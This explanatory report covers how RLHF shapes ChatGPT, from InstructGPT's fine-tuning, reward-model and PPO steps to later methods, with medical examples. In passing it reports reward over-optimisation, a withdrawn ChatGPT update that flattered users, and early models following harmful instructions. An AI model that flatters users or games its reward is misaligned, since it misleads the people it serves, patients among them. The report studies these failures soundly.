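# Reinforcement learning from human feedback in ChatGPT: effects on user intent, coherence and usefulness, and limits in healthcare

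## What RLHF was meant to fix, and how its effects can be measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce answers that people prefer. People compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. OpenAI used this method to turn GPT-3, a system that continued whatever text it received, into one that follows instructions. In November 2022 it released ChatGPT, a conversational system trained in much the same way.

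RLHF was meant to produce a model that does what its user wants. Judging whether it succeeds takes care, because "what the user wants" can mean more than one thing and today's ChatGPT was shaped by much besides RLHF.

### What a base model does

GPT-3 is a *base model*: its developers trained it only to predict the next piece of text. They split a very large collection of text, much of it from the web, into tokens (words or parts of words). At each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to raise

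$$\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

the summed log-probability of the tokens that really did come next. To generate text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats the process. No term in the sum refers to a user.

OpenAI gave an example of the consequence in *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, its January 2022 announcement of InstructGPT, the instruction-following version of GPT-3. The prompt asked for an explanation of the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 continued it with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old", then with similar lines about relativity, the big bang and evolution. This is a reasonable prediction, because on a web page the prompt could easily be part of a list of exercises and be followed by another one. InstructGPT's reply began "People went to the moon".

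Paying customers had this problem too. GPT-3 was OpenAI's only commercial product at the time, and Fortune (2022) reported that it could be very difficult to get text from it in the form a user wanted. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that predicting the next word is different from "safely and effectively doing a task the user wants to perform". Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) made the same point at the start of the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They called the language-modelling objective "misaligned", meaning that it trains the model for something other than the behaviour developers want. Besides leaving requests unanswered, this mismatch can produce wrong answers, because when many web pages repeat a mistake, the most likely continuation repeats it too.

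GPT-3 could often still do the task if a customer wrote a few worked examples before the real request (a *few-shot prompt*), which made an answer the most likely continuation. So the base model already had at least some of the ability, but it didn't answer by default when somebody simply asked. A fair estimate of what RLHF adds therefore compares the RLHF model with a base model given a good prompt, as well as with one given only the request. Ouyang and colleagues made both comparisons.

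### Intent, coherence and usefulness

*User intent* is what the user wants from a request, whether stated or not. Ouyang and colleagues divided it into explicit intentions, such as following the instruction, and implicit ones, such as staying truthful and not being biased, toxic or otherwise harmful. For example, someone who asks for a two-paragraph summary of a report states the length, but also wants the summary to contain no invented figures. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made nearly the same division when he told Axios that AI systems must follow intentions "stated and unstated", but he was referring to the intentions of "operators", which could also include businesses that build on the model.

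The two parts can conflict, as when a user asks for something dangerous. Both are also hard to measure in practice. The people whose judgements trained InstructGPT were about 40 paid contractors, known as *labelers*, and most of the prompts they read came from OpenAI's customers. A labeler had to work out from the prompt alone what its writer wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and not to "human values" at large.

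*Coherence* means consistency, both within an answer and across a conversation. Consistency within an answer was not GPT-3's main problem, since by Fortune's account it could already compose long passages that readers often could not tell from human writing. Consistency across a conversation also requires using earlier messages. If a woman mentions in her first message that she is pregnant and asks about a painkiller ten messages later, a coherent reply takes the pregnancy into account. InstructGPT's training did not reward this directly. It scored one response to one prompt at a time, so earlier turns counted only when the prompt contained them.

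*Usefulness*, how much an answer helps, is the slipperiest of the terms, because researchers measure it in three ways that need not agree.

The most common measure is rater preference, in which a person picks the better of two answers or scores a single answer. Ouyang and colleagues relied mainly on this, counting how often labelers preferred each model's output to that of a fixed comparison model and also collecting scores from 1 to 7. Rater preference works for any request, including a poem or a list of ideas, but it is close to what RLHF trains the model to increase. A higher preference rate after RLHF therefore shows that the training worked, but is weaker evidence that anyone is better off. The InstructGPT team also tested prompts from new customers and used labelers who had produced no training data. This helps guard against a model that has only fitted the tastes of the first 40 labelers,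 though the new labelers were still judging answers to other people's questions.

Task success compares the answer with a standard that does not depend on whether the rater likes it, such as whether software passes its tests, a diagnosis matches the confirmed one, or a summary keeps to two paragraphs. This measure is more reliable, but it works only where such a standard exists. About 57% of the requests in the InstructGPT data were for open-ended generation, which mostly has no such standard.

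The user's outcome is what happens to the person afterwards, such as whether a patient went to the emergency department when she needed to, or whether a doctor chose a better treatment with the model's help than without it. Measuring outcomes is slow and expensive because researchers have to follow people rather than assess texts. The InstructGPT evaluation does not measure them.

Two examples show how these measures can diverge. InstructGPT sometimes hedged at length over simple questions that had a fairly clear answer. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had told labelers to reward humility about what one knows. Labelers may therefore have favoured hedged answers, and the reward model may have learned that preference. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the model the company released that September, warns that the company's health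 tests can favour long answers, which have more chances to meet the graders' criteria. Extra length can raise the score without helping a patient or clinician, so OpenAI now deducts points for it. Because the meaning of "more useful" depends on how it is measured, this report gives the measure used in each study described below.

### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

Ouyang and colleagues trace RLHF to 2017 work by Paul Christiano and colleagues, who used human preferences to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents. The method was attractive because people can often recognise good behaviour that they cannot easily define with a formula. Researchers then applied the method to text. Daniel Ziegler and colleagues used it in 2019 to make a model continue passages in a given style, and in 2020 Nisan Stiennon and colleagues used it to train models to write summaries that people preferred.

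In early 2022, InstructGPT extended the same procedure from summarization to nearly anything that OpenAI's customers typed, from brainstorming to answering questions, and it became the default model in the company's paid service. The extra training for the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation (a petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a million billion operations per second), which added less than 2% to the 3,640 used to train GPT-3 itself. ChatGPT followed in November 2022 and made a conversational model of this kind available to the general public.

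### What ChatGPT is now, and why RLHF is hard to single out

The name ChatGPT has since covered many models. GPT-6 Astra reached paying subscribers in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra, for the hardest projects, and GPT-6.2 Sol, for everyday work, followed in November. Besides replying to messages, the September model can fill in online forms, do research on the web, and install and test software, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

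OpenAI does not publish its full training method. The short section on data and training in the GPT-6 Astra system card describes reinforcement learning that teaches the model to reason by producing a long internal chain of thought before it answers. The section does not mention human preference rankings or a reward model. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI says it teaches the model its Model Spec, the company's written rules for how models should behave, through a large and varied set of examples. It also credits improvements in "our grading during reinforcement learning", but does not specify there who or what does the grading.

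A second document, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), was published under European Union rules and lists the sources of training data. These include web pages, material from partner organisations, conversations from ChatGPT users who have not opted out, text generated by other AI models, and examples of work that experienced professionals created for training. It does not list preference rankings either. Their absence is weak evidence of anything, because the form covers where the data came from, not what the developer did with them. As recently as December 2025, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* listed information from "human trainers" among the company's training data. Human preferences very probably still play some part in training, but outsiders cannot tell how much they contribute.

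This makes it hard to explain the behaviour of the current product. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra shows "substantial improvements in understanding user intent", and it credits the model as a whole to years of work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. Even if the claim is right, comparing Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, would not show which of these was responsible, because OpenAI states that Astra is not a fine-tuned version of an earlier model, so everything may have changed at once. Some of Astra's training text also came from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. If human feedback shaped those models, some of its influence could reach Astra through their writing, before labelers rank any of Astra's own answers. The collection of web text ran until about May 2026 and presumably includes a lot of chatbot prose too. A base model free of any trace of RLHF, as GPT-3 was,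 may now be hard to find.

Most evidence about cause and effect therefore comes from older models or from open ones, whose parameters anyone can download. With these models, researchers can train one copy of a base model with RLHF and leave another without it. InstructGPT's labelers wrote some answers before they ranked any, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate the written answers (*supervised fine-tuning*, or SFT). Comparing InstructGPT with plain GPT-3 therefore mixes the effect of imitation with the effect of preferences. Researchers can isolate the effect of preferences only by comparing InstructGPT with the SFT model. People often use "RLHF" loosely for the whole sequence, which can have a larger effect than the preference training alone.

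The clean experiments on RLHF were run on older models. Results from a 2022 model are good evidence about RLHF itself, but it is uncertain how well they apply to systems that reason at length before answering.

### Why healthcare is a hard case

The first warning about medical use came from InstructGPT's own developers. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that in many domains developers should deploy large language models "only with great care, or not at all". Medical diagnosis comes first in their list of examples, ahead of decisions about credit, employment and housing, and law enforcement. OpenAI has since changed its tone, writing in the GPT-6 Astra system card that chatbots can help consumers understand their health and professionals deliver better care, and reporting scores on several health tests. The two statements do not directly contradict each other, because explaining a condition is different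 from diagnosing one, but a person describing symptoms to a chatbot can go from seeking an explanation to seeking a diagnosis within a sentence.

The 2022 paper does not explain why diagnosis is special beyond the high stakes, but the faults it lists in InstructGPT suggest some reasons. The researchers thought that perhaps the greatest limitation was that the models mostly followed the user's instruction even where this could lead to harm in the real world. The models also sometimes accepted a false premise in a question. Patients often bring false premises to doctors, usually a diagnosis they have already settled on.

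A patient's request may also be *underspecified*, meaning that it lacks information a correct answer needs. For example, a man who asks how much ibuprofen he can take for a sore knee may not mention that he takes warfarin, a blood thinner, because he doesn't know that the combination raises his risk of bleeding. A rater who sees only his question might well mark the usual dose as helpful. But he also wants to avoid bleeding, though he hasn't said so, and a response that serves that wish has to include a question about his other medicines before it gives a dose.

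A rater's approval is also weaker evidence of quality for a medical answer than for a summary or a poem. OpenAI screened its labelers for sensitivity to the preferences of different groups and for skill at spotting harmful output, not for medical training. A lay reader can tell that an answer is clear and kind but may be unable to tell that it is wrong. Averages can hide dangerous errors as well. If raters preferred one model's answers nine times in ten, its preference rate would look excellent even if the tenth answer told someone having a heart attack to go to bed.

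Different kinds of evidence suit different questions about RLHF. Theorists work out what training on preferences would produce under stated assumptions, which real labelers and training runs may not satisfy. Experiments that compare one model with and without RLHF, or with different feedback, can isolate its effect, but they usually use older or smaller models and often measure only rater preference. In simulated conversations, a program plays the user, so researchers know what the user wanted and can count how often the model's replies stopped matching that goal, though real people may behave differently. Records of ChatGPT use show people's actual aims and habits, but they include no comparable group using a model without RLHF. Physicians who grade health answers catch errors that lay raters miss, although they judge the text and not what a patient does after reading it. Trials with patients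 and clinicians come closest to measuring outcomes, but because they test a whole product, even a clear result doesn't show how much RLHF contributed.

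## How ChatGPT is trained on human feedback, step by step

OpenAI has described ChatGPT's training only in outline. OpenAI (2022) wrote in the post introducing ChatGPT that it had used "the same methods as InstructGPT", with slight differences in how it collected the data. Because OpenAI described InstructGPT's training in detail, with numbers, that description is the best guide to how the original ChatGPT was trained. It also makes the later changes easier to see.

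The recipe has three steps: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, training a reward model to predict labelers' rankings, and reinforcement learning to raise the scores that the reward model gives. Ouyang and colleagues assembled a different set of training prompts for each step:

| Step | Training prompts | Written by labelers | Typed by customers | What people added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | An example answer |
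| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

### Learning from written examples

GPT-3's customers seldom typed plain instructions, presumably because the model handled them badly, so OpenAI had few to start from and had labelers write some. The labelers invented some tasks freely, wrote others with several worked examples, and based the rest on uses that customers had mentioned when applying for access. OpenAI trained an early model on answers to these prompts and offered it on the Playground, its web page for trying out models. The customer prompts in the table come from what customers typed there. OpenAI took at most 200 prompts from any one customer and never split a customer's prompts between training and testing.

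For each prompt in the supervised set, a labeler wrote an answer. Training then raised the log-probability of that answer, using the same kind of sum as in base-model training but over the labeler's words. The answers were short, averaging 38 tokens for prompts that labelers had written and 88 for prompts from customers.

When OpenAI released ChatGPT, it pointed out that imitation has a weakness, because the ideal answer depends on the information the model has, while the example reflects what its human writer knows. If a labeler looks up the maximum daily dose of paracetamol and writes it down, a model that already has this fact learns to state it, but one that lacks it learns to state some dose with the same confidence. Examples also show only good answers, so unlike rankings, they don't indicate which of two flawed answers is worse.

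Comparing the published SFT model with the model trained by reinforcement learning is a slightly imperfect test of what preference training added, for two reasons. First, human rankings had a small influence on which SFT model was selected. Ouyang and colleagues ran the supervised training for 16 passes over the examples because labelers preferred the later versions, even though the model's predictions of unseen examples got worse after the first pass. They then used the reward model's scores to choose which version to keep. Second, reinforcement learning started from a different model, trained with two passes over the examples and some of GPT-3's original training text mixed in.

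### Who ranked the answers, and what they were told to reward

OpenAI recruited about 40 labelers through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked model answers and wrote replies to delicate prompts. They also said for which topics or cultural groups they could recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI's researchers graded the replies and compared the flags and rankings with their own, looking for about 75% agreement. The test therefore favoured people whose judgements were already close to OpenAI's.

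Nineteen labelers answered a voluntary demographic survey. About three quarters were under 35. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22%, and Americans 17%. Nearly nine in ten had a bachelor's or master's degree, and none had a doctorate.

Labelers saw a prompt and several answers. They scored each answer from 1 to 7, ticked boxes such as "gives harmful advice", and then ranked the answers, with ties allowed. OpenAI trained the reward model only on the rankings and dropped the ties.

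OpenAI's written instructions called for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless. A helpful answer used clear language, avoided rambling, and addressed the question the user meant to ask, even if the user had worded it wrongly. If an instruction was too confusing, the helpful response was to ask for clarification. These three aims can conflict, and OpenAI changed which took priority. Helpfulness came first while labelers were producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness came first in the final evaluations, "since this is what we really care about", as Ouyang and colleagues put it. Under the evaluation rules, a much more helpful answer could still rank above a slightly more truthful one, except in high-stakes areas such as medical advice. A warm, thorough medical answer with a small error could therefore have ranked higher in the training data than the evaluation rules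 would have allowed.

OpenAI also told labelers to skip prompts whose task was very unclear and, generally, evaluations for which they lacked the expertise. Both rules make sense for collecting reliable data, but they remove examples of two kinds that are common among medical questions, those that leave out something important and those that only a clinician can judge. During reinforcement learning, the reward model still has to score answers to such questions, and it does so by extrapolating from easier ones. Some ambiguous prompts did stay in the data, since labelers marked about 8% of the reward model's training prompts as ambiguous and ranked the answers anyway.

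Training labelers agreed with each other on which answer was better 72.6% of the time. Agreement was 77.3% in a separate group that produced no training data and 73% among researchers in OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, so the disagreement seems to reflect the difficulty of the task more than carelessness. To save money, OpenAI had only one person judge most comparisons, so the data rarely reveal which judgements other labelers would have disputed.

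### Turning rankings into a score

The reward model is a language model with a different final layer. In GPT-3, that layer turns the network's internal state into a probability for every possible next token. Ouyang and colleagues replaced it with one that outputs a single number, $r_\theta(x,y)$, the score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters for every InstructGPT model, including the largest, which has 175 billion, because training a reward model that large was unstable.

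Labelers never supplied scores for it to copy, only orderings. Training therefore looks for scores that make the observed orderings likely. The model treats the gap between two scores as the log-odds that a labeler prefers the higher-scoring answer, an assumption known as the Bradley–Terry model. For one pair of answers, the loss, which training reduces, is

$$\ell = -\log \sigma(d), \qquad d = r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l),$$

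where $y_w$ is the answer the labeler preferred, $y_l$ is the other, and $\sigma(d) = 1/(1+e^{-d})$ turns the gap $d$ into a probability. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, and training lowers the average of $\ell$ over all of them.

A ranking of four answers, A over B over C over D, yields six pairs: AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD. Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.2. The gap is 1.0, so the predicted chance that a labeler prefers A is $\sigma(1.0)$, or 73%, and the loss for this pair is $-\log 0.73 = 0.31$. If the labeler had preferred B, the loss would have been 1.31, and training would have raised B's score relative to A's until B eventually scored higher. If C scores −0.3 and D scores −1.0, the six losses average 0.29. BC has the largest loss, 0.47, because its gap is only 0.5.

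A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, so the 33,207 rankings contain roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons before ties are removed. These comparisons are far from independent, and when OpenAI shuffled them together as if they were, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Processing all the pairs from one ranking together prevented the overfitting and took less compute, because the model had to read each answer only once.

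The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score would not change it. OpenAI set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the labelers' own example answers averaged 0. An answer that scores 2.0 therefore has a predicted 88% chance of being preferred to one that scores 0.

The reward model's loss function doesn't account for how much better one answer is than another. An answer that loses because it is clumsy and one that loses because it recommends a dangerous dose each count as one lost comparison. The model can learn from rankings alone that a kind of answer often loses, but not how serious its faults are.

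To test how well reward models predict the preferences of new people, Ouyang and colleagues split the labelers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of the labelers they had trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of the unseen group 69.6% of the time. Labelers agree with each other 73% of the time, but a model could predict their choices more accurately than that. If each labeler sided with the majority 84% of the time on every pair, two of them would agree about 73% of the time, and a model that always predicted the majority's choice would be right 84% of the time. Some of the reward models' misses may therefore be their own errors rather than the result of disagreement among labelers.

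### Training against the score

In the next step, reinforcement learning, the model receives a customer's prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters. InstructGPT went through 256,000 such rounds, about eight for each of its 31,000 prompts. Labelers did not rank these answers, so human judgement entered only through the reward model.

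The training maximises

$$E_{(x,y)\sim \pi_\phi}\left[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, E_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi_\phi(x)\big].$$

Here $\pi_\phi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$, and $\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability it gave that answer at the start of this step. The expression in the first brackets is the score minus the *KL penalty*, which discourages the model from moving away from its starting point. The penalty is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of that log-ratio over the model's own answers. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty, and OpenAI used 0.02. The last term addresses a side effect described below.

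Suppose an answer has a score of 2.0 and a log-probability ratio of 15. With a coefficient of 0.02, the penalty is 0.02 × 15 = 0.3, and the net reward is 1.7. A log ratio of 15 means that the model is now $e^{15}$, or more than three million, times as likely to write this exact answer as it was at the start. Spread evenly over an answer of 100 tokens, that is about 16% more probability for each token. If another answer to the same prompt scores only 1.9 but has a log ratio of 5, its net reward is higher, at 1.8. The penalty can therefore change which of two answers with similar scores gets the higher net reward, but a large enough gain in score can still outweigh the penalty for a large change in probability. At this coefficient, the log ratio would have to reach 100 to cancel the whole score of 2.0.

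The penalty exists because the reward model only predicts human preferences. It learned mostly from answers written by the supervised models, and its scores become less reliable as answers differ more from those. If it overrates an unfamiliar kind of answer, reinforcement learning will train ChatGPT to produce more of that kind. This is *over-optimisation*, in which the score keeps rising while true quality falls. OpenAI attributed the first ChatGPT's wordiness to over-optimisation and to a bias in the training data, where trainers had preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive.

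Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes the adjustments. A second network, the value function, starts as a copy of the reward model and learns to estimate how much reward to expect as an answer unfolds. PPO makes an answer's tokens more likely if the answer earns more reward than expected, and less likely if it earns less. The model writes 512 answers at a time and PPO processes them in eight groups, so the model has already changed by the time PPO reaches the later groups. Large changes based on outdated answers can ruin a model, and PPO prevents them by *clipping* the credit for a change. If a token in a better-than-expected answer had a probability of 0.10 when the model wrote it, raising that probability above 0.12, a 20% increase, brings no extra credit. Likewise, lowering the probability of a token in a worse-than-expected answer by more than 20% brings no extra credit.

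Clipping limits how much the model changes with each batch of answers, while the KL penalty penalizes its total change. The penalty is needed because InstructGPT's training had about 500 batches, and small changes in the same direction add up.

Even with both restraints, reinforcement learning made the model worse at some tasks, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The last term of the objective counters this by mixing in next-token prediction on GPT-3's original training text. OpenAI used eight passages of that text for every answer and set $\gamma$ to 27.8. Labelers liked the resulting model about as much as the one trained without this term, and it regained most of the lost performance, though it still scored below GPT-3 on two reading tests and on translation. Ouyang and colleagues also tried raising $\beta$ instead, but that lowered the reward a good deal and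 never fully restored the reading scores.

A developer can repeat the ranking and reinforcement steps. Labelers rank the improved model's answers, and the developer trains a new reward model on those rankings, so that its training data includes answers like the ones it has to score. For InstructGPT, most rankings still compared answers from the supervised models. OpenAI ran several rounds of this process for ChatGPT.

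### From single prompts to conversations

ChatGPT began as a model from the GPT-3.5 series, which succeeded GPT-3. For the supervised step in 2022, OpenAI had people it called AI trainers write conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. The trainers could draw on replies that a model suggested, so the examples included some machine-written text. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT examples, which it converted to dialogue.

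Trainers who played both the user and the assistant had the advantage of knowing what the user wanted, which InstructGPT labelers had to guess. But they also had little reason to have the assistant ask about it, so their conversations may contain fewer requests for clarification than real ones need. This is a guess, because OpenAI has not published the data.

For the reward model, trainers chatted with the system. OpenAI then picked one of the model's messages at random, generated several alternatives to it, and had trainers rank them. The history up to that message is the prompt $x$ in the loss above. So if $h_t$ is the conversation up to and including the user's $t$-th message, the reward model learns a score

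$$r_\theta(h_t, y_t)$$

for the reply $y_t$.

Human rankings teach the model to use context because the ranking of a reply depends on the conversation before it. "Yes, ibuprofen is fine for that" may be the best of four replies to a single question about a headache, but it should rank last if the user said ten messages earlier that she is eight months pregnant. To predict both rankings, the reward model has to take account of the earlier message. Parameter changes that make the chat model use that message too then raise its reward, so they persist.

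However, each score applies to a single reply. OpenAI's description doesn't mention anyone continuing the conversation from each alternative reply to see which produced a better conversation. InstructGPT's training ended each round after one answer. If ChatGPT's did the same, as OpenAI's phrase "the same methods" suggests, training could not credit an earlier message with the reward from a later one. A method aimed at whole conversations would instead maximise something like $E[R(h_T)]$, where $R$ scores the finished conversation $h_T$ after $T$ messages.

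The difference shows up when a request leaves out important details, as in the ibuprofen question from the man on warfarin. Asking about his other medicines helps only in the next exchange, when he mentions the warfarin and the advice changes. A careful trainer might still rank that reply first, but she would have to imagine the next exchange, while a reply that states the usual dose already looks complete. In a 2022 post, OpenAI listed as a known limitation that the model usually guessed what an ambiguous query meant, when ideally it would ask. Judging one reply at a time is a plausible cause, though OpenAI did not say so. The model did sometimes ask, and one of the sample conversations in the same post begins with ChatGPT asking a programmer for more of his code.

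The procedure for training the original ChatGPT is public, but the announcement does not include the number of trainers, conversations or rankings, the labelling instructions, or the coefficients.

### What OpenAI has disclosed since

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) gives the fullest later account, published after the company withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. OpenAI fine-tunes a base model on ideal responses, then has it write answers that are rated, and uses reinforcement learning to make each answer more or less likely according to its rating. This process resembles the one from 2022, but existing models now write some of the ideal responses, and many reward signals have replaced the single one. Some of these signals assess whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the company's written rules, and liked by users.

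OpenAI said that the relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour, but it published neither the weights nor the formula. The simplest possibility is a weighted sum,

$$R(x,y) = \sum_i w_i\, r_i(x,y).$$

Changing the weights of reward signals can change what the model learns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal scores an accurate answer 2 and a flattering one 1, while a signal for user approval scores them 0 and 2. On the main signal alone, the accurate answer scores higher. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the accurate answer gets 1.2 and the flattering one gets 1.4, so the model learns to flatter even though neither signal has changed. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for the update it withdrew, saying that a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had, with other changes, weakened the influence of the "primary reward signal". The company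 did not say what that primary signal was or whether it came from human rankings.

Users' ratings have one advantage over labelers' rankings, which is that the user made the request and knows what she wanted. But she sees only one answer, while labelers compare several, and she rates it before she can know whether the advice worked. For example, a patient can give a thumbs-up to a reassuring answer about a lump before she knows whether the lump is harmless.

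OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) shows that a reward applied only in one setting can affect ChatGPT's behaviour in others. OpenAI used a dedicated reward to train a "Nerdy" personality that ChatGPT users could once select. In 76% of the datasets the company examined, that reward scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem. The Nerdy setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its mentions of goblins. As these mentions became more common in training with the Nerdy prompt, they also rose by almost the same proportion without it. OpenAI then found many of them in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, a later model. It attributed the spread to a loop in which rewarded answers become examples for further training and strengthen the habit.

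The goblins did no harm, but an over-agreeable manner could spread from casual chat to medical advice in the same way. In its post, OpenAI also gives details it leaves out elsewhere. It confirms that a model's own output is reused as example answers, and mentions "preference data" as one place such output might be reused. This is modest evidence that OpenAI still trained on preferences in 2026, but it is unknown whether people or other models supplied them.

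The written rules among the reward signals are the Model Spec, which OpenAI first published in 2024. It serves part of the purpose that the labelers' instructions served for InstructGPT, but it is public and much longer. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) consists mostly of direct instructions to the model, including an order of priority for conflicting instructions. Many of its principles come with a short prompt, a good response and a bad one. OpenAI said in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that no single method teaches all of this, and that instruction-following, safety limits, personality and the expression of uncertainty often need different techniques. It also said that the Model Spec is not a full account of how it trains its models.

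It does name *deliberative alignment*, which OpenAI introduced in late 2024 for models that reason before answering. The model learns the text of the relevant rules and reasons about them before it replies. During reinforcement learning, another language model, given the rules, grades the answers. This is the clearest case in which OpenAI has said an AI grader does work that a reward model trained on human rankings did for InstructGPT. People still decide the rules but no longer have to judge each kind of answer.

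OpenAI's models do not always follow the Model Spec. OpenAI tested them on scenarios covering the document and found that GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. The comparison slightly disadvantages older models because OpenAI tested them against newer rules.

According to the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also penalises cheating and unauthorised actions during training tasks. It gives the model worked problems on particular difficulties, such as how to respond to a user who shows signs of mental health trouble, and trains it to resist malicious instructions written by an automated attacker. According to the summary of Astra's training data, OpenAI uses specialised models, some of them from other companies, to generate examples for purposes that include instruction following and safety, so much of the work that 40 contractors once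 did by hand now has an automated counterpart.

### Methods known from open models

OpenAI leaves most of the algorithms out of its accounts. In its 2025 post, it refers to "reinforcement learning" without naming PPO, so outsiders can't tell whether it still uses PPO. Developers of open models publish much more, including the methods they now use in place of parts of InstructGPT's training process.

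*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) dispenses with both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. *InstructionCP* (2024), a paper on adapting language models to new languages, lists it among several methods that train on preferences more directly. DPO starts from a formula for the model that would best satisfy the KL-penalised objective, and turns it round so that the model's own probabilities imply a reward. For each pair of answers, the loss is

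$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]\big),$$

where $\rho(y)$ is the log-ratio for answer $y$: the logarithm of its probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the starting model. This loss has the same form as the reward model's. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a log-ratio of 4 for the preferred answer and −6 for the other gives a gap of 1.0, and so again a predicted preference of 73% and a loss of 0.31. The difference is that reducing this loss changes the language model itself.

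This makes DPO simpler to run and means it needs less computation. In its basic form, however, DPO learns from a fixed collection of answers, many of which may come from another model, while PPO training keeps scoring new answers from the model being trained. Researchers often call both methods "RLHF", but an experiment on an open model trained with DPO is evidence about learning from preferences and only indirect evidence about the procedure that produced ChatGPT.

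*InstructionCP* also describes another variant, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which only needs people to label each answer as desirable or undesirable. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are labels of this kind. OpenAI has not said that it uses either method for ChatGPT.

AI graders can also replace the labelers. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published an early version called Constitutional AI in 2022. A model compared two answers against written principles, and its choices trained the reward signal for harmlessness. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI later released the data and code for Tülu 3, a family of open models from 2024. These models were trained with DPO on preference data that came largely from ratings by GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's models. Human preferences could therefore influence Tülu 3 indirectly, through what GPT-4o had learned from OpenAI's trainers.

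Tülu 3's last stage used *verifiable rewards*, which require no judgment of human preferences. A program sets the reward by checking whether the final number in a mathematics problem is right or whether an answer follows a stated format. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, relied heavily on such checks for R1, the open reasoning model it released in January 2025. It also replaced PPO with a method that needs no value function. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and training compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If two of four answers are right and earn 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.5, and training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. For open-ended requests, DeepSeek went back to reward models that predict human preferences.

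OpenAI very likely uses verifiable rewards too, because its list of reward signals includes correctness and its reasoning models learned to reason through reinforcement learning. It has not published how it checks answers or how much of the training depends on these checks. Where such checks exist, they fix a problem that OpenAI admitted in 2022, when it wrote that reinforcement learning had "no source of truth". A program can check a dose calculation against the right number, but it can't check in the same way whether a parent should take a feverish child to hospital tonight. For questions like that, researchers have begun to use rubrics written by physicians as the reward.

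## What theory says the method can and cannot deliver

RLHF's training objective has an exact solution, so one can calculate from the starting model and the rewards which answers a perfectly trained model would give. This shows what the method would achieve if every step of training worked, and which problems it would leave unsolved.

### What a perfectly trained model would do

Take a single prompt $x$ and leave out the term that mixes in GPT-3's original training text. Training then looks for the answer probabilities $\pi(y\mid x)$ with the highest value of average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, give the solution:

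$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x).$$

The formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then divides by $Z$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. No other policy does better, because the objective equals $\beta \log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

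Suppose a user writes "I keep getting headaches, what should I take?" and the model has three possible replies. With invented numbers and $\beta = 0.2$, the formula gives:

| Reply | Starting probability | Reward | Multiplier $e^{r/\beta}$ | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct advice | 50% | 1.0 | 148.4 | 92% |
| Clarifying question | 10% | 0.8 | 54.6 | 7% |
| Vague hedge | 40% | 0.2 | 2.7 | 1% |

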